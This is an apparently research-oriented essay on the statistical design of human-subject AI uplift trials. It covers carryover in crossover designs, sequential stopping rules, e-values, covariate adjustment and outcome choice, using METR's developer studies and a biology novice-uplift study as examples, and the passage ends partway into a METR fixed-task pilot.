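The length of breaks varies widely across AI studies. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) left 15 minutes between programming tasks, which is enough time to rest but hardly enough to forget the previous task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) left a week between sessions and gave participants a different document each time.

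*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) left 28 days between sessions, and 17 of its 68 participants did not return for the second. At that rate, the accountancy firm would have to recruit 46 trainees to keep 34, and the 12 who left would cost about $3,200. Participants could also practise with AI elsewhere during a month-long gap.

### Evidence that AI use changes later unaided work

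The most direct evidence on cₐ comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in all. Participants worked on problems for about 10 to 15 minutes, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant then lost access to it without warning, and everyone did the last few problems alone.

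| Task | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone after working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment's result is probably too large because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that test with the AI's help but not without it. The second experiment fixed this by screening people before they had the assistant, and the difference shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. If cₛ were zero, a crossover using those problems would overstate the benefit of AI by 3 points.

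People who had used AI also gave up more readily. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. The difference was smaller in the second experiment (10% and 7%) and not significant. Both experiments made it unusually tempting to rely on the AI, because the assistant already had the solution to every problem and participants faced no penalty for wrong answers. People with a reason to check the AI's work might be affected less.

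The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use a GPT-4 tutor freely earned practice grades 48% higher than the control group's, but scored 17% lower than that group on a later exam without the tutor. The review also describes a trial in which 52 developers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't.

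How people use the AI seems to affect how well they later work without it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles, where participants who requested help did worse once it was gone. People chose how to use the AI in both studies, so the results may partly reflect existing differences between them. Wu and colleagues did randomly vary the cost of a request, and lowering it led people to ask more often.

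Participants can also learn from the AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment in cancer diagnosis, separates a "tool" effect, which lasts only while the AI is available, from a "trainer" effect, which remains in people's unaided work afterwards. A trainer effect makes cₐ positive, and a crossover then tends to understate uplift. A planner who does not know whether participants will learn from the AI or rely on it cannot predict the direction of the bias.

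### Whether METR's developers had enough practice

METR's first study, which found that AI slowed experienced developers down, prompted debate about the developers' practice with the AI tool. Only 44% of them had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the study. METR gave the developers basic live training and checked that they could prompt Cursor, accept its changes and undo them.

In July 2025, the blogger Simon Willison argued that METR's AI coding study mainly showed how steep the learning curve is, because developers who had to fit AI into an existing routine would slow down at first. *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, credits Emmett Shear with the fullest version of this objection and calls it the strongest one against the study.

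METR's data do not show the improvement that a steep learning curve would predict. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks for each developer made little difference to the slowdown, and developers showed no clear gain over their first 50 hours with Cursor. Nate Rush, a co-author of the study, replied to Willison that some earlier trials had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools than METR's developers had. Inexperience alone therefore cannot explain why METR's result was different.

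A commenter on the essay, who had advised METR on statistics, noted that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better as Cursor users. These ratings are weak evidence of their skill, because the same developers badly misjudged their own speed.

A benefit could still take hundreds of hours to appear, as Rush accepted. The data on heavy users come from one or two people, and Becker and colleagues say the analysis lacks the power for strong conclusions. The study is better evidence about developers with moderate experience than about what they might achieve after a year.

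Rush also raised the possibility that long practice with AI makes people worse at working without it. The measured speedup would then grow even if AI helped no more than before, which is a problem for any study of experienced users. Suppose trainees score 66 with the assistant and 56 without it. If a year of relying on it lowers the second score to 50 and leaves the first unchanged, uplift rises from 10 points to 16.

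The essay suggests repeating the study with people who have used such tools full time for at least a few weeks. Recruiting people who already have that experience would not distinguish greater skill with AI from weaker skill without it. Randomly assigning people to the weeks of practice would, if the researchers reported performance both with and without AI. However, this would be a comparison between people, so it would need many more than 16 participants.

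### What the remedies cost

Each marked set costs the accountancy firm $220 in pay and marking, and its crossover with 34 trainees costs about $16,700 before fixed costs. The next table shows what each remedy would add.

| Remedy | What it deals with | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours of AI training for everyone | Trainees still learning the assistant during the trial | $5,400 |
| One marked practice set in each condition | The steepest part of both learning curves | $15,000 |
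| Different but matched accounts in each session | Memory of the answers | Only the writing of the accounts |
| Analysing the first session only | All carryover | No money, but power falls from 80% to about 30% |
| A between-subject trial with 126 trainees | All carryover | $17,400 |

Training people before the study is cheap in a crossover because the design needs few participants. The Active Site trial gave everyone a four-hour course, and doing the same for 126 trainees would cost the firm about $20,000. Training makes the result apply to somewhat more practised users, but it cannot prevent an AI session from affecting the unaided session that follows.

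Practice until performance levels off is more thorough. Medical researchers do something similar, which *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* calls active washout. Patients switch treatments at once, but measurement starts only after the effect of the earlier treatment has gone and the patient has reached a steady state. A firm could likewise let trainees settle into each condition before the marking counts toward the results. It should fix the amount of practice in advance or use the same stopping rule in both conditions. Each marked set adds about $7,500 to the cost, so this method is too expensive for a skill that takes weeks to level off.

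Using a different but matched task in each session is the cheapest way to limit carryover, and every crossover study should do this where people would remember the answers. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) used four groups so that each of its two programming tasks appeared equally often with and without AI, and equally often first and second. People given a new task can't reuse their earlier answers, but they can still reuse the methods they learned.

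Analysing only the first session costs nothing extra and removes carryover completely, because there is no earlier session to affect it. Liu and Zhang recommend collecting the second session in most cases, because the first remains a valid experiment by itself. But researchers should name the main analysis before seeing the results. If they expect to rely on the first session, they need 126 trainees, and the second session no longer reduces the number they must recruit.

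### When a crossover is safe

For the same number of people, a crossover can tolerate a surprising amount of carryover and still detect an effect. Willan, in *Using the maximum test statistic in the two-period crossover clinical trial*, gives the condition under which it has more power than an analysis of the first session alone:

(cₐ − cₛ)/δ < 2 − √(2(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.5 the right-hand side is 1, so the carryover difference can be almost as large as the effect. *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986) judged that so much carryover was unlikely in many trials of treatments that relieve a chronic disease without curing it. But at that limit, the crossover estimate is only half the true effect. If the bias is in the other direction, the crossover overestimates the effect, which accounts for part of the apparent gain in power.

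A stricter comparison asks which design comes closer to the true effect for the same money. With W people in the crossover, or B people in a between-subject trial, the crossover has the smaller typical error if

((cₐ − cₛ)/2)² + 2σ²(1 − ρ)/W < 4σ²/B

A budget of $16,700 pays for 34 trainees in a crossover or about 61 in a between-subject trial. At that budget, the crossover is more accurate as long as the two carryovers differ by less than about 7.5 points. Doubling the budget lowers this limit to 5.3 points, because adding trainees reduces random error but not the bias from unequal carryover.

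A small pilot cannot estimate the difference between the two carryovers. Liu and colleagues analysed 585 people to detect a 6-point change in just one of them. The planner therefore has to argue from the task that the difference will be small. This argument is strong if participants already know both the work and the AI, the sessions are short, the tasks are new each time and nobody receives feedback until the end. It is weak if participants are novices learning a procedure. In a misuse study, a novice who learns the procedure from AI may also do better in the later unaided session, which would make a dangerous model look less helpful than it is.

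Researchers should therefore use a crossover only if they can argue, before collecting data, that half the largest plausible difference between the two carryovers is too small to change the decision the study will inform. Otherwise, each person should work in only one condition.

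## Checking the data early and stopping

If carryover rules out a crossover, the accountancy firm has to return to a trial in which each trainee works in one condition, but it may not need every trainee in the plan. If the assistant helps a great deal, the first 80 marks could be enough to show it, and if it does nothing, most of the remaining money is wasted. A sequential test lets the firm check the data at planned points as they come in while controlling the false positive rate, which an ordinary test no longer does once someone looks early.

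### Why unplanned looks mislead

Suppose the assistant has no effect, and the firm tests the marks after each fifth of the trainees, planning to stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, puts the chance of at least one false positive at 14%. Five independent tests would give 23%, but these tests overlap because each includes all the earlier marks. The chance is 8% with two tests, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

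The same thing happens less visibly when a team finishes its trial, finds a p-value of 0.08 and recruits another 20 people to see whether it falls. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had already analysed interim results. Respondents for 38 of the trials answered a question about stopping rules, and 22 of those trials had none.

### Planned thresholds

Pocock's method uses the same stricter threshold at every look. For five equally spaced looks, a threshold of p < 0.0158 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Dividing 5% by five would give 0.01, which is stricter than necessary because each look includes the data from earlier looks.

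In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed stopping thresholds that start very strict and loosen at each look. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives the threshold at look j of K as c√(K/j) standard errors from zero. For five looks, c is about 2.04. In the accountancy trial, one arm's total lead in marks must therefore reach the same figure at every look, and a lead that large is almost impossible with only a few trainees. A simpler rule, named after Haybittle and Peto, requires p < 0.001 at every early look and p < 0.05 at the end. Its overall false positive rate is slightly above 5%.

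| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

*Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, objects that using the same threshold at every look makes it rather easy to stop on thin evidence, and can leave a trial with a final p-value of 0.03 that does not count as significant. The second problem occurs in Pocock's own example, a lymphoma trial in which tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another, for a p-value of 0.039 at the fifth and last look. That result misses Pocock's threshold but would just have met O'Brien and Fleming's. The team has to choose the rule before it sees any data, because otherwise it could pick whichever one its result satisfies.

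### The maximum and the average sample

The firm wants 90% power to detect a 10-point gain (d = 0.5), which requires 168 trainees if the data are analyzed only once, at the end. The next table gives the sample sizes for several sequential versions of this trial, using Pocock's figures for five looks at the data and the textbook chapter's multipliers for three looks.

| Design | Maximum | Average if the assistant adds 10 points | Average if it adds nothing |
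|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis | 168 | 168 | 168 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, three looks | 171 | 134 | 170 |
| Pocock, three looks | 194 | 121 | 192 |
| Pocock, five looks | 203 | 115 | 198 |

The maximum sample size rises because the final threshold is stricter, so a trial that runs to the end needs more people for the same power. Most trials of an effective assistant stop early, which lowers the average. With three looks, Pocock's design stops at the first look 39% of the time and at the second 34%. O'Brien and Fleming's design stops at the first look only 6% of the time, since the estimate would have to exceed about 18 points, but at the second 53% of the time.

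If the assistant doesn't help, the study rarely stops early, so the firm pays for nearly the maximum number of trainees. At $270 per trainee, Pocock's five looks save about $14,000 on average if the gain is 10 points and cost about $8,000 extra if there is none. The firm can expect to save money only if it thinks the chance of a 10-point gain is above 36%. For O'Brien and Fleming's three looks, the break-even chance is about 6%, so they are the better choice for most teams with a fixed budget.

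After the first few looks, adding more brings little benefit. Pocock calculated that testing after every pair of participants would raise the maximum sample to 242 and leave the average at 117, slightly worse than with five looks. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (He, Cro and Billot, 2025) likewise finds that most of the saving comes with the first four analyses, including the final one. It also shows that very early looks are of little use under O'Brien and Fleming's rule. In a sepsis trial with two interim looks, moving the first from 33% to 57% of the patients would have raised the chance of stopping there from 2% to 28% if the drug worked as hoped. But rescheduling both looks would have reduced the average sample only from 263 to 253, so the exact timing matters little.

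### Looks at irregular times

Trainees seldom arrive in equal batches. Error spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, replaces the fixed schedule with a function that sets how much of the 5% false positive rate a team may have used by any stage. One version, which behaves much like Pocock's rule, allows

error used so far = 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718t)

where t is the fraction of the planned data already collected. If the first look comes at 30% of the data, the team can use a threshold of 0.021. If the next comes at 60%, the running total rises to 3.5%, and software works out the threshold that uses up the difference. At t = 1 the total is 5%.

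The team therefore doesn't have to fix the number or timing of looks at the data beforehand, as long as it chooses them for reasons unrelated to the results, such as the calendar. Scheduling an extra look because the last one was promising brings back some of the added risk of a false positive.

### Stopping because success is unlikely

A futility rule ends a trial that has little chance of showing an effect. Suppose the firm plans a single final analysis of 168 trainees, but will stop at 84 if the trainees with the assistant are not ahead. If the assistant adds 10 points, the rule stops only about 1% of trials, and most of those would not have shown an effect anyway. The rule therefore lowers power by less than half a percentage point. If the assistant has no effect, the rule stops half of all trials, and the average sample falls from 168 to 126.

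He and colleagues cite a reanalysis of ADRENAL, a trial of a steroid for septic shock that ran to its full size. With four looks at the data and a futility rule, the trial could have stopped after 2,926 of its 3,658 planned patients.

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, recommends making futility rules non-binding. With a non-binding rule, the team calculates its success thresholds as if the rule did not exist, so it can ignore the rule without raising the false-positive rate. A binding rule allows slightly easier thresholds, but only if the team always obeys it.

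Futility rules are less suited to AI evaluations than to drug development, where a company can abandon a product that seems not to work. In a misuse study, the absence of uplift may be the most important finding, and showing it requires a narrow confidence interval. If the accountancy trial stops at 84 trainees with an estimate of zero, the interval runs from about −9 to 9 points, compared with −6 to 6 for the full trial. A rule that stops a study whenever AI shows no benefit would also tend to end one like METR's first before it could establish a slowdown. Teams that want to measure harm or rule out benefit should instead stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough.

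### What early stopping does to the estimate

A trial that stops early for success tends to exaggerate the effect, because it stops when the estimate happens to be high. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials with a true effect of d = 0.35 and up to ten looks at the data under Pocock's rule. The estimated effect averaged 0.53 in the significant trials and 0.23 in the others.

In a trial of fixed size, overestimates and underestimates balance out if researchers publish everything. The average across all the simulated trials, which could stop early, was still too high at 0.45. An early overestimate due to chance ends the trial and remains in the results, while an early underestimate leads to more data, which pull the estimate back up. Statistical methods can adjust estimates and intervals for this bias, though the chapter says researchers rarely use them. The team should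 choose one in advance and report the adjusted estimate.

### Tests that remain valid at any time

Some tests need no schedule. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares two specific claims, such as that the assistant adds 10 points and that it adds nothing. After every pair of trainees, the analyst divides the probability of the marks so far under the first claim by their probability under the second. For 90% power and a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring a benefit, she accepts the first claim once this ratio reaches 36, accepts the second once it falls to about 0.1, and otherwise continues.

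With a known standard deviation, this test takes an average of roughly 100 trainees if the assistant adds 10 points, 75 if it adds nothing, and about 150 if it adds 5 points, which is still fewer than 168. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* therefore overstates the difficulty when it suggests that medical researchers avoided the test because it can run indefinitely if the true effect lies between the two claims. But an individual trial can run much longer than the average, and few funders will approve a study with no maximum size.

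E-values give a more general guarantee. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, explain them as the winnings from a series of bets. Start with $1, and pair each person who has AI with one who does not. Before seeing a pair's results, stake a fraction λ of the money on the AI user. If only the AI user succeeds, D is 1. If only the other person succeeds, D is −1, and if both succeed or both fail, it is 0. After n pairs the money amounts to

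E = (1 + λD₁)(1 + λD₂) … (1 + λDₙ)

If AI has no effect, every bet is fair, and the chance that fair bets ever turn $1 into $40 is at most 1 in 40. A team that declares a benefit when E reaches 40 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 2.5%, no matter how often it checks the data or why it stops.

If AI raises the success rate from 20% to 35%, the best stake is 37% of the money, and the bets reach $40 after about 131 pairs on average. A conventional trial that analyses the data once needs about 138 people per arm for 80% power. The e-value test therefore needs only slightly fewer people on average, and some trials will need many more pairs. A stake suited to a much larger or smaller effect would raise the average number of pairs needed.

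A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. There is a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence, from the first participant to the last, contains the true effect, so anyone can use the current interval at any time. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In one common version, the interval extends about 3.0 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, even at the sample size the analyst tuned it for. Matching the width of an ordinary interval would take about 2.4 times as many people.

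Teams using Bayesian methods may stop a trial when the probability that AI helps, given the data and a prior, passes a threshold such as 97.5%. If true effects across many trials follow the prior, at least 97.5% of the benefits these teams declare will be real, regardless of when they stop. This does not limit the false positive rate among trials of tools that don't help. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial with 20 checks of the data, and using the 97.5% threshold led to a false finding of benefit about 13.5% of the time when none existed. They had to raise the threshold to about 99.8% to lower that rate to 2.5%.

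They then compared methods that all met this limit. O'Brien–Fleming-style thresholds had 86.1% power, the e-value test 72.3% and the stricter Bayesian rule 68.8%. The e-value test had more power than these planned thresholds only when the team monitored the data continuously.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Planned looks | The chosen false positive rate over the whole schedule | A larger maximum sample |
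| Wald's test | Both error rates, for the two effects named in advance | No upper limit on the sample |
| E-values and confidence sequences | The chosen error rate at any stopping time | Lower power or wider intervals |
| Bayesian threshold | Correct probabilities if the prior is right | Simulations to find the false positive rate, and often a much stricter threshold |

Bayesian methods can also estimate how likely a study is to reach a useful answer if it continues, which matters to its funders. A breast cancer trial, CALGB 49907, stopped at 633 patients out of a possible 1,800 once that probability passed 80%.

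Planned looks are the better choice for an uplift study with a few sensible dates for analysis. E-values suit studies where nobody can predict when the next look will come or whether another team will add participants later. Newer methods may narrow the gap between the two approaches. For example, *Confidence Horizons* (2026) presents intervals that extend Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's tests to continuous monitoring.

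### When stopping early saves anything

Stopping early saves only the participants the team has not yet recruited. At each look, some participants have joined but have no result yet. Their number equals the recruitment rate multiplied by the delay before results arrive. If ten trainees join each week and marking takes two weeks, 20 are always waiting for a result. With O'Brien and Fleming's three looks, this delay reduces the firm's average saving from 34 trainees to about 22. If all the trainees take the test on the same day, stopping early saves none of them.

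Slow paperwork has the same effect as slow outcomes. In Pocock's lymphoma example, the team analysed the final results more than a year after the last patient had joined. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, say that formal stopping rules spread slowly in medicine partly because interim data in the 1970s seldom reached anyone in time.

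Stopping early could have saved the Active Site trial very little. Hong and colleagues randomized all 153 people in a single batch, so by the time they could first check the data, they had already recruited and trained everyone. Ending two weeks early would have saved ten sessions per person, worth at most about $160,000 at the hourly rate Active Site advertised in 2026, or 8% of the trial's cost. It would also have changed the outcome from success within eight weeks to success within six. The usual stopping thresholds assume that each check adds finished results from new people, whereas an early check in this trial would have measured the same people sooner.

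Short tasks suit sequential tests much better. A team that uses an online panel can release 40 places at a time, score the work overnight and decide the next day whether to release more. Software tasks that arrive over months and take a few hours each would also work.

Examples from human-subject AI evaluations are hard to find. *Group Sequential Designs Applied in Psychological Research* (Weigl and Ponocny, 2020) illustrates the method with an existing survey of how positively men and women viewed their lives. A single analysis needed 170 people, and a design with two looks at the data needed at most 176, only six more. The difference was significant at the first look, so the study would have stopped at 88 people. We can't tell from one example chosen for a tutorial how much teams usually save.

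Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that teams mainly aim to describe how people use AI. A team with that aim has less reason to stop at the first significant result, because it would then miss later observations.

If participants or session staff learn from an early look that the AI arm is ahead, people in the control arm may give up or start using AI. Pocock recommended that only a small committee see the results by arm, and the FDA asks for the same in its draft, even when participants know which arm they are in. In a small AI evaluation, one outside statistician could take the committee's place.

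### Changing the sample size midway

A team can also use early data to correct its plan without testing for an effect. It pools the marks from both arms, so that nobody can see which is ahead, and re-estimates the standard deviation it had guessed. With two equal arms, the variance of the pooled marks is σ² + δ²/4, where σ is the standard deviation within each arm and δ is the difference between their means. Suppose the team planned for a difference of 10 points and a standard deviation of 20, but the pooled marks have a standard deviation of 25.5. Then σ is about 25, and the sample required for 80% power rises from 126 to 198.

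The pooled figure does not show which arm is doing better, so the team cannot use it to extend only the promising trials. The FDA draft accepts an ordinary final test after a sample size change based on this figure in a reasonably large two-arm trial with a numerical outcome. Re-estimating the sample size from the observed difference between the arms is riskier and can more than double the false positive rate if the analysis does not account for it. Anyone who knows the re-estimation rule may also be able to work out the interim effect from the new sample size.

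For a yes-or-no outcome, the pooled success rate p̄ replaces the standard deviation. If the team wants to detect a ratio r between the arms, the implied rates are

p₁ = 2p̄/(1 + r) and p₂ = r × p₁

Suppose Active Site had recruited in two waves, and only four of the first 75 people had completed the core tasks, a pooled rate of 5.3% instead of the 30% its plan implied. Detecting a doubling from 3.6% to 7.1% with 90% power would take about 680 people per arm, not 75. The planned gain of 21.6 percentage points would already have looked unattainable, because at that pooled rate the arms could differ by at most 10.7 points, even if nobody in the control arm succeeded.

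Four successes are too few to set a precise new sample-size target. The 95% interval for the pooled rate runs from about 1.5% to 13%, and the required sample ranges from 2,500 people per arm at the low end to about 260 at the high end. Still, checking the data halfway through recruitment would have shown that the plan could not work. The team could then have recruited far more people, switched to a more common outcome while still blind to the arms, or saved the cost of the second wave. A sensible protocol sets a maximum sample size in advance and states what the team will do if the new target exceeds it.

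### Trials that keep running and add new models

Some medical trials run indefinitely, with researchers adding treatments as they appear and dropping those that fail while recruitment and the control arm continue. REMAP-CAP, a trial of treatments for pneumonia, began enrolling COVID-19 patients within two days of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic. According to Sokolova and Sokolov, it eventually randomized more than 24,000 patients across 66 treatments in 15 countries.

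The continuous trial that Righetti mentions in his METR essay would work similarly. The organizers would not have to set up the laboratory, design the tasks and get ethics approval again for each model. If each model had its own arm, they could also estimate each model's effect separately.

The saving in participants is smaller than it may appear. If the accountancy firm tests one assistant at a time against newly recruited controls, with 63 trainees per arm, testing five assistants takes 630 people, the same as five separate trials. If it always tests two assistants at once against a shared control group, each assistant needs about 95 people instead of 126. Reusing all the earlier controls would save more, but they may no longer be comparable.

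Unaided performance can change over time. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies are building AI into search engines and that AI-generated text is spreading online, so a control group with ordinary internet access may get more help from AI each year. Later recruits may also differ in skill, hear about the tasks from earlier participants or meet more experienced staff. If unaided marks rise by g points from one period to the next and a share s of the controls comes from the earlier period, the trial overestimates the new assistant's benefit by s × g.

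If the firm adds 63 old controls to 63 new ones, the standard error falls from 3.6 to 3.1 points, but half of any drift in unaided marks becomes bias in the estimate. Reusing the old controls makes the estimate more accurate only if the drift is less than about 3.6 points. The firm cannot check this reliably, because its estimate of the drift also has a standard error of 3.6 points.

The main comparison should therefore use only controls randomized during the same period as the new model's users, and controls randomized earlier should go in a secondary analysis. A continuous trial must keep recruiting people to work without AI for as long as it runs, which will become harder as more people refuse.

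## Getting more information from each participant

Much of the spread in the accountancy trial's marks comes from differences in the skill trainees already had. If the firm measures that skill before the trial, it can remove most of the effect of those differences on the result. It then needs fewer trainees, even if each works in only one condition.

### A skill test before the trial

Suppose every trainee takes a short accounts test before the firm assigns the arms. The analyst then fits

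y = α + δx + β(t − t̄) + e

where y is a trainee's mark, x is 1 with the assistant and 0 without it, t is her test score and t̄ is the average score. The estimate of δ is the raw difference between the arms minus β times the difference in their average test scores. If the assistant's arm happened to score 4 points higher on the test, and each test point predicts half a mark, 2 points of that arm's lead came from luck in the assignment.

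If the test explains a share R² of the variance in marks within each arm, the required sample becomes

n per arm = 2σ²(1 − R²)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

With R² = 0.4, the firm needs 38 trainees per arm instead of 63, or 40% fewer. R² is the square of the correlation between test and mark, so a weakly correlated test helps little. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the sample by 25%, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by 9%.

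A one-hour test at $40 per trainee cuts the trial's variable cost from $34,000 to about $23,600. In general, a test saves money if it costs less per person than R²/(1 − R²) times the cost of a participant. If each trainee costs $270, the test can cost up to $180 per person when R² = 0.4, but only $27 when R² = 0.09.

A saving of 40% is optimistic for this trial. With an intraclass correlation of 0.4, stable differences between participants make up 40% of the variance in a single mark, so even a perfect test could explain no more than that. One practice set of accounts would give an R² of 0.16, and four sets would give 0.29.

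A skill test is more useful when each trainee does several tasks. If each trainee does five sets of accounts, stable differences between trainees make up 77% of the variance in their average marks. A test that captures four-fifths of those differences reduces the number of trainees needed per arm from 33 to 13, if the assistant helps everyone equally. Without a test, each arm would need at least 26 trainees, however many tasks they did. In a crossover, a skill test adds little because each trainee is already compared with herself.

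A test of unaided work may also be a poor guide to how well people work with AI. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, the two abilities correlated at only 0.34. By their estimates, even a perfect test of unaided ability would reduce the number of participants needed by roughly 12% if each answered one question, and by 45% if each answered twenty. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed therefore recommend measuring participants' skill with AI too.

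### Adjusting without introducing bias

In 2008, the statistician David Freedman pointed out that adjustment can make a randomized trial's estimate less precise, and that the usual standard errors can be wrong. In response, Winston Lin showed in 2013 that adjustment cannot reduce precision in large samples if the analyst lets β differ between the arms. Robust standard errors, which do not assume the same spread in both arms, are then accurate or slightly too large. With two arms of equal size, the simpler regression above is just as precise.

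These results hold even if the regression describes the relationship between test and mark incorrectly, because random assignment already makes the comparison fair. A small bias remains in small samples, so a team with 20 people per arm is better off adjusting for one good test than for ten background questions.

Trainees must take the test before they are assigned to groups, because adjusting for something the assistant can change removes part of the assistant's effect from the estimate. For example, if the assistant helps mainly by letting trainees check more invoices in the time available, comparing trainees who checked the same number would hide most of the benefit. The team should also name the test in its analysis plan, since trying ten adjustments and reporting the best one is a form of p-hacking.

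Yes-or-no outcomes are usually analyzed with logistic regression, where adjusting for skill changes what the odds ratio means. The adjusted ratio compares people of equal skill, and it is usually further from 1 than the ratio for the whole group, even when the arms are perfectly balanced. Reporting the adjusted difference in success rates, averaged over all participants, avoids this confusion.

The firm can also use the scores to stratify assignment, sorting trainees into groups, such as the top, middle and bottom thirds, and randomly splitting each group between the arms. This matters most in small trials, since with 20 people per arm the average test scores typically differ by about a third of a standard deviation by chance. If scores follow a normal distribution, thirds capture 79% of the variance that the exact score would explain, and halves capture 64%, so it is best to stratify and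 also adjust for the exact score. An analyst who ignores the groups in the analysis will report a standard error that is too large and lose much of the benefit.

### Pass marks and graded scores

If the firm records only whether each trainee reaches a pass mark, it needs a larger sample. The table shows how much larger, assuming that marks average 56 without the assistant, the standard deviation is 20 and the assistant adds 10 points. The last column gives the number of trainees needed for 80% power.

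| Outcome | Pass without AI | Pass with AI | Trainees per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark out of 100 | n/a | n/a | 63 |
| Pass mark of 56 | 50% | 69% | 102 |
| Pass mark of 73 | 20% | 37% | 114 |
| Pass mark of 82 | 10% | 22% | 152 |
| Pass mark of 86 | 6.6% | 16% | 186 |

At the hardest pass mark, the trial needs three times as many people to detect the same improvement. A skill test also helps less, because a test that explains 40% of the variance in the marks explains only about 11% of the variance in pass-or-fail results when 6.6% of people pass.

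Pass or fail is still the right outcome when unfinished work has no value. In the Active Site trial, the AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps but slightly behind on completing all three core tasks. A score that gave a point for each step would have favoured AI, although the extra progress produced no extra completions. Researchers also have to decide how many points each step is worth, and should do so before seeing the results. Several of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees still favoured scoring the parts of a complex task, because a single final result discards so much information. A team can name a graded score as its main outcome and also report completion, as long as it doesn't later present whichever looks better as the main result.

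Markers also disagree about graded scores. Suppose this disagreement accounts for a fifth of the variance in the trainees' marks. Averaging two markers' scores would reduce the number of trainees needed per arm from 63 to 57, saving about $3,200. The second marker would cost $6,800, so the firm should recruit the extra trainees instead. If the participants were lawyers, adding a second marker would probably be cheaper.

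### Testing novices on computer-based tasks

Researchers can measure performance much faster on tasks with an answer key than in laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with computer-based biology problems. The team, mainly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, used ten tasks from eight benchmarks.

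The study had 57 participants. Ten people without scientific or technical backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks. Each worked in one condition and typically did one task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, compared with 156 scheduled hours per person in the Active Site trial.

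In a study by Zhang and colleagues, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy was about three and a half times as high. If each person had answered one question, detecting that increase with 80% power would have taken about 106 people per arm. The study used far fewer people because the ten in the first group answered many questions in both conditions.

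But those ten people provide only weak evidence about novices in general. If the benefit of AI varies between people as much as in Riedl and Weidmann's data, that variation alone produces a standard error of about 0.37 on the log-odds scale with a sample of ten. The published interval for the whole study implies a standard error of only 0.24. The measured increase with AI is large enough that other novices would probably benefit too, but the size of that benefit is less certain than the interval suggests. The ten also alternated conditions in a fixed rather than random order, and some had experience of testing language models.

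The AI users did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the study gave everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and the two groups had similar scores. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of four benchmarks, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, for example by 60.5% to 42.2% on one multiple-choice benchmark.

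Zhang and colleagues also gave partial credit. On questions with several correct options, they counted how many choices a participant would have to add or remove to match the answer key. They collected people's best guesses at regular intervals too, which showed when AI helped without requiring more participants. By both measures, the AI users generally did better, and their scores on most benchmarks rose over time while the control group's barely changed.

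The Active Site trial used models from the same period and found no clear benefit. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and outcomes, so the difference in results doesn't establish that AI helps people think but not work with their hands. Answering correctly on a screen is only one step in a long process, and the laboratory participants also had to carry out the procedures, notice their own mistakes, and keep going for eight weeks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show how well its results would transfer to a laboratory. Fast computer-based studies can help identify where models give useful help and which parts of the work are worth testing in a slower trial.

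### Comparing two AI systems

After its second developer study, METR considered returning to fixed tasks, which the researchers choose. Its later pilot used a fixed task and gave every participant an AI system.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model).

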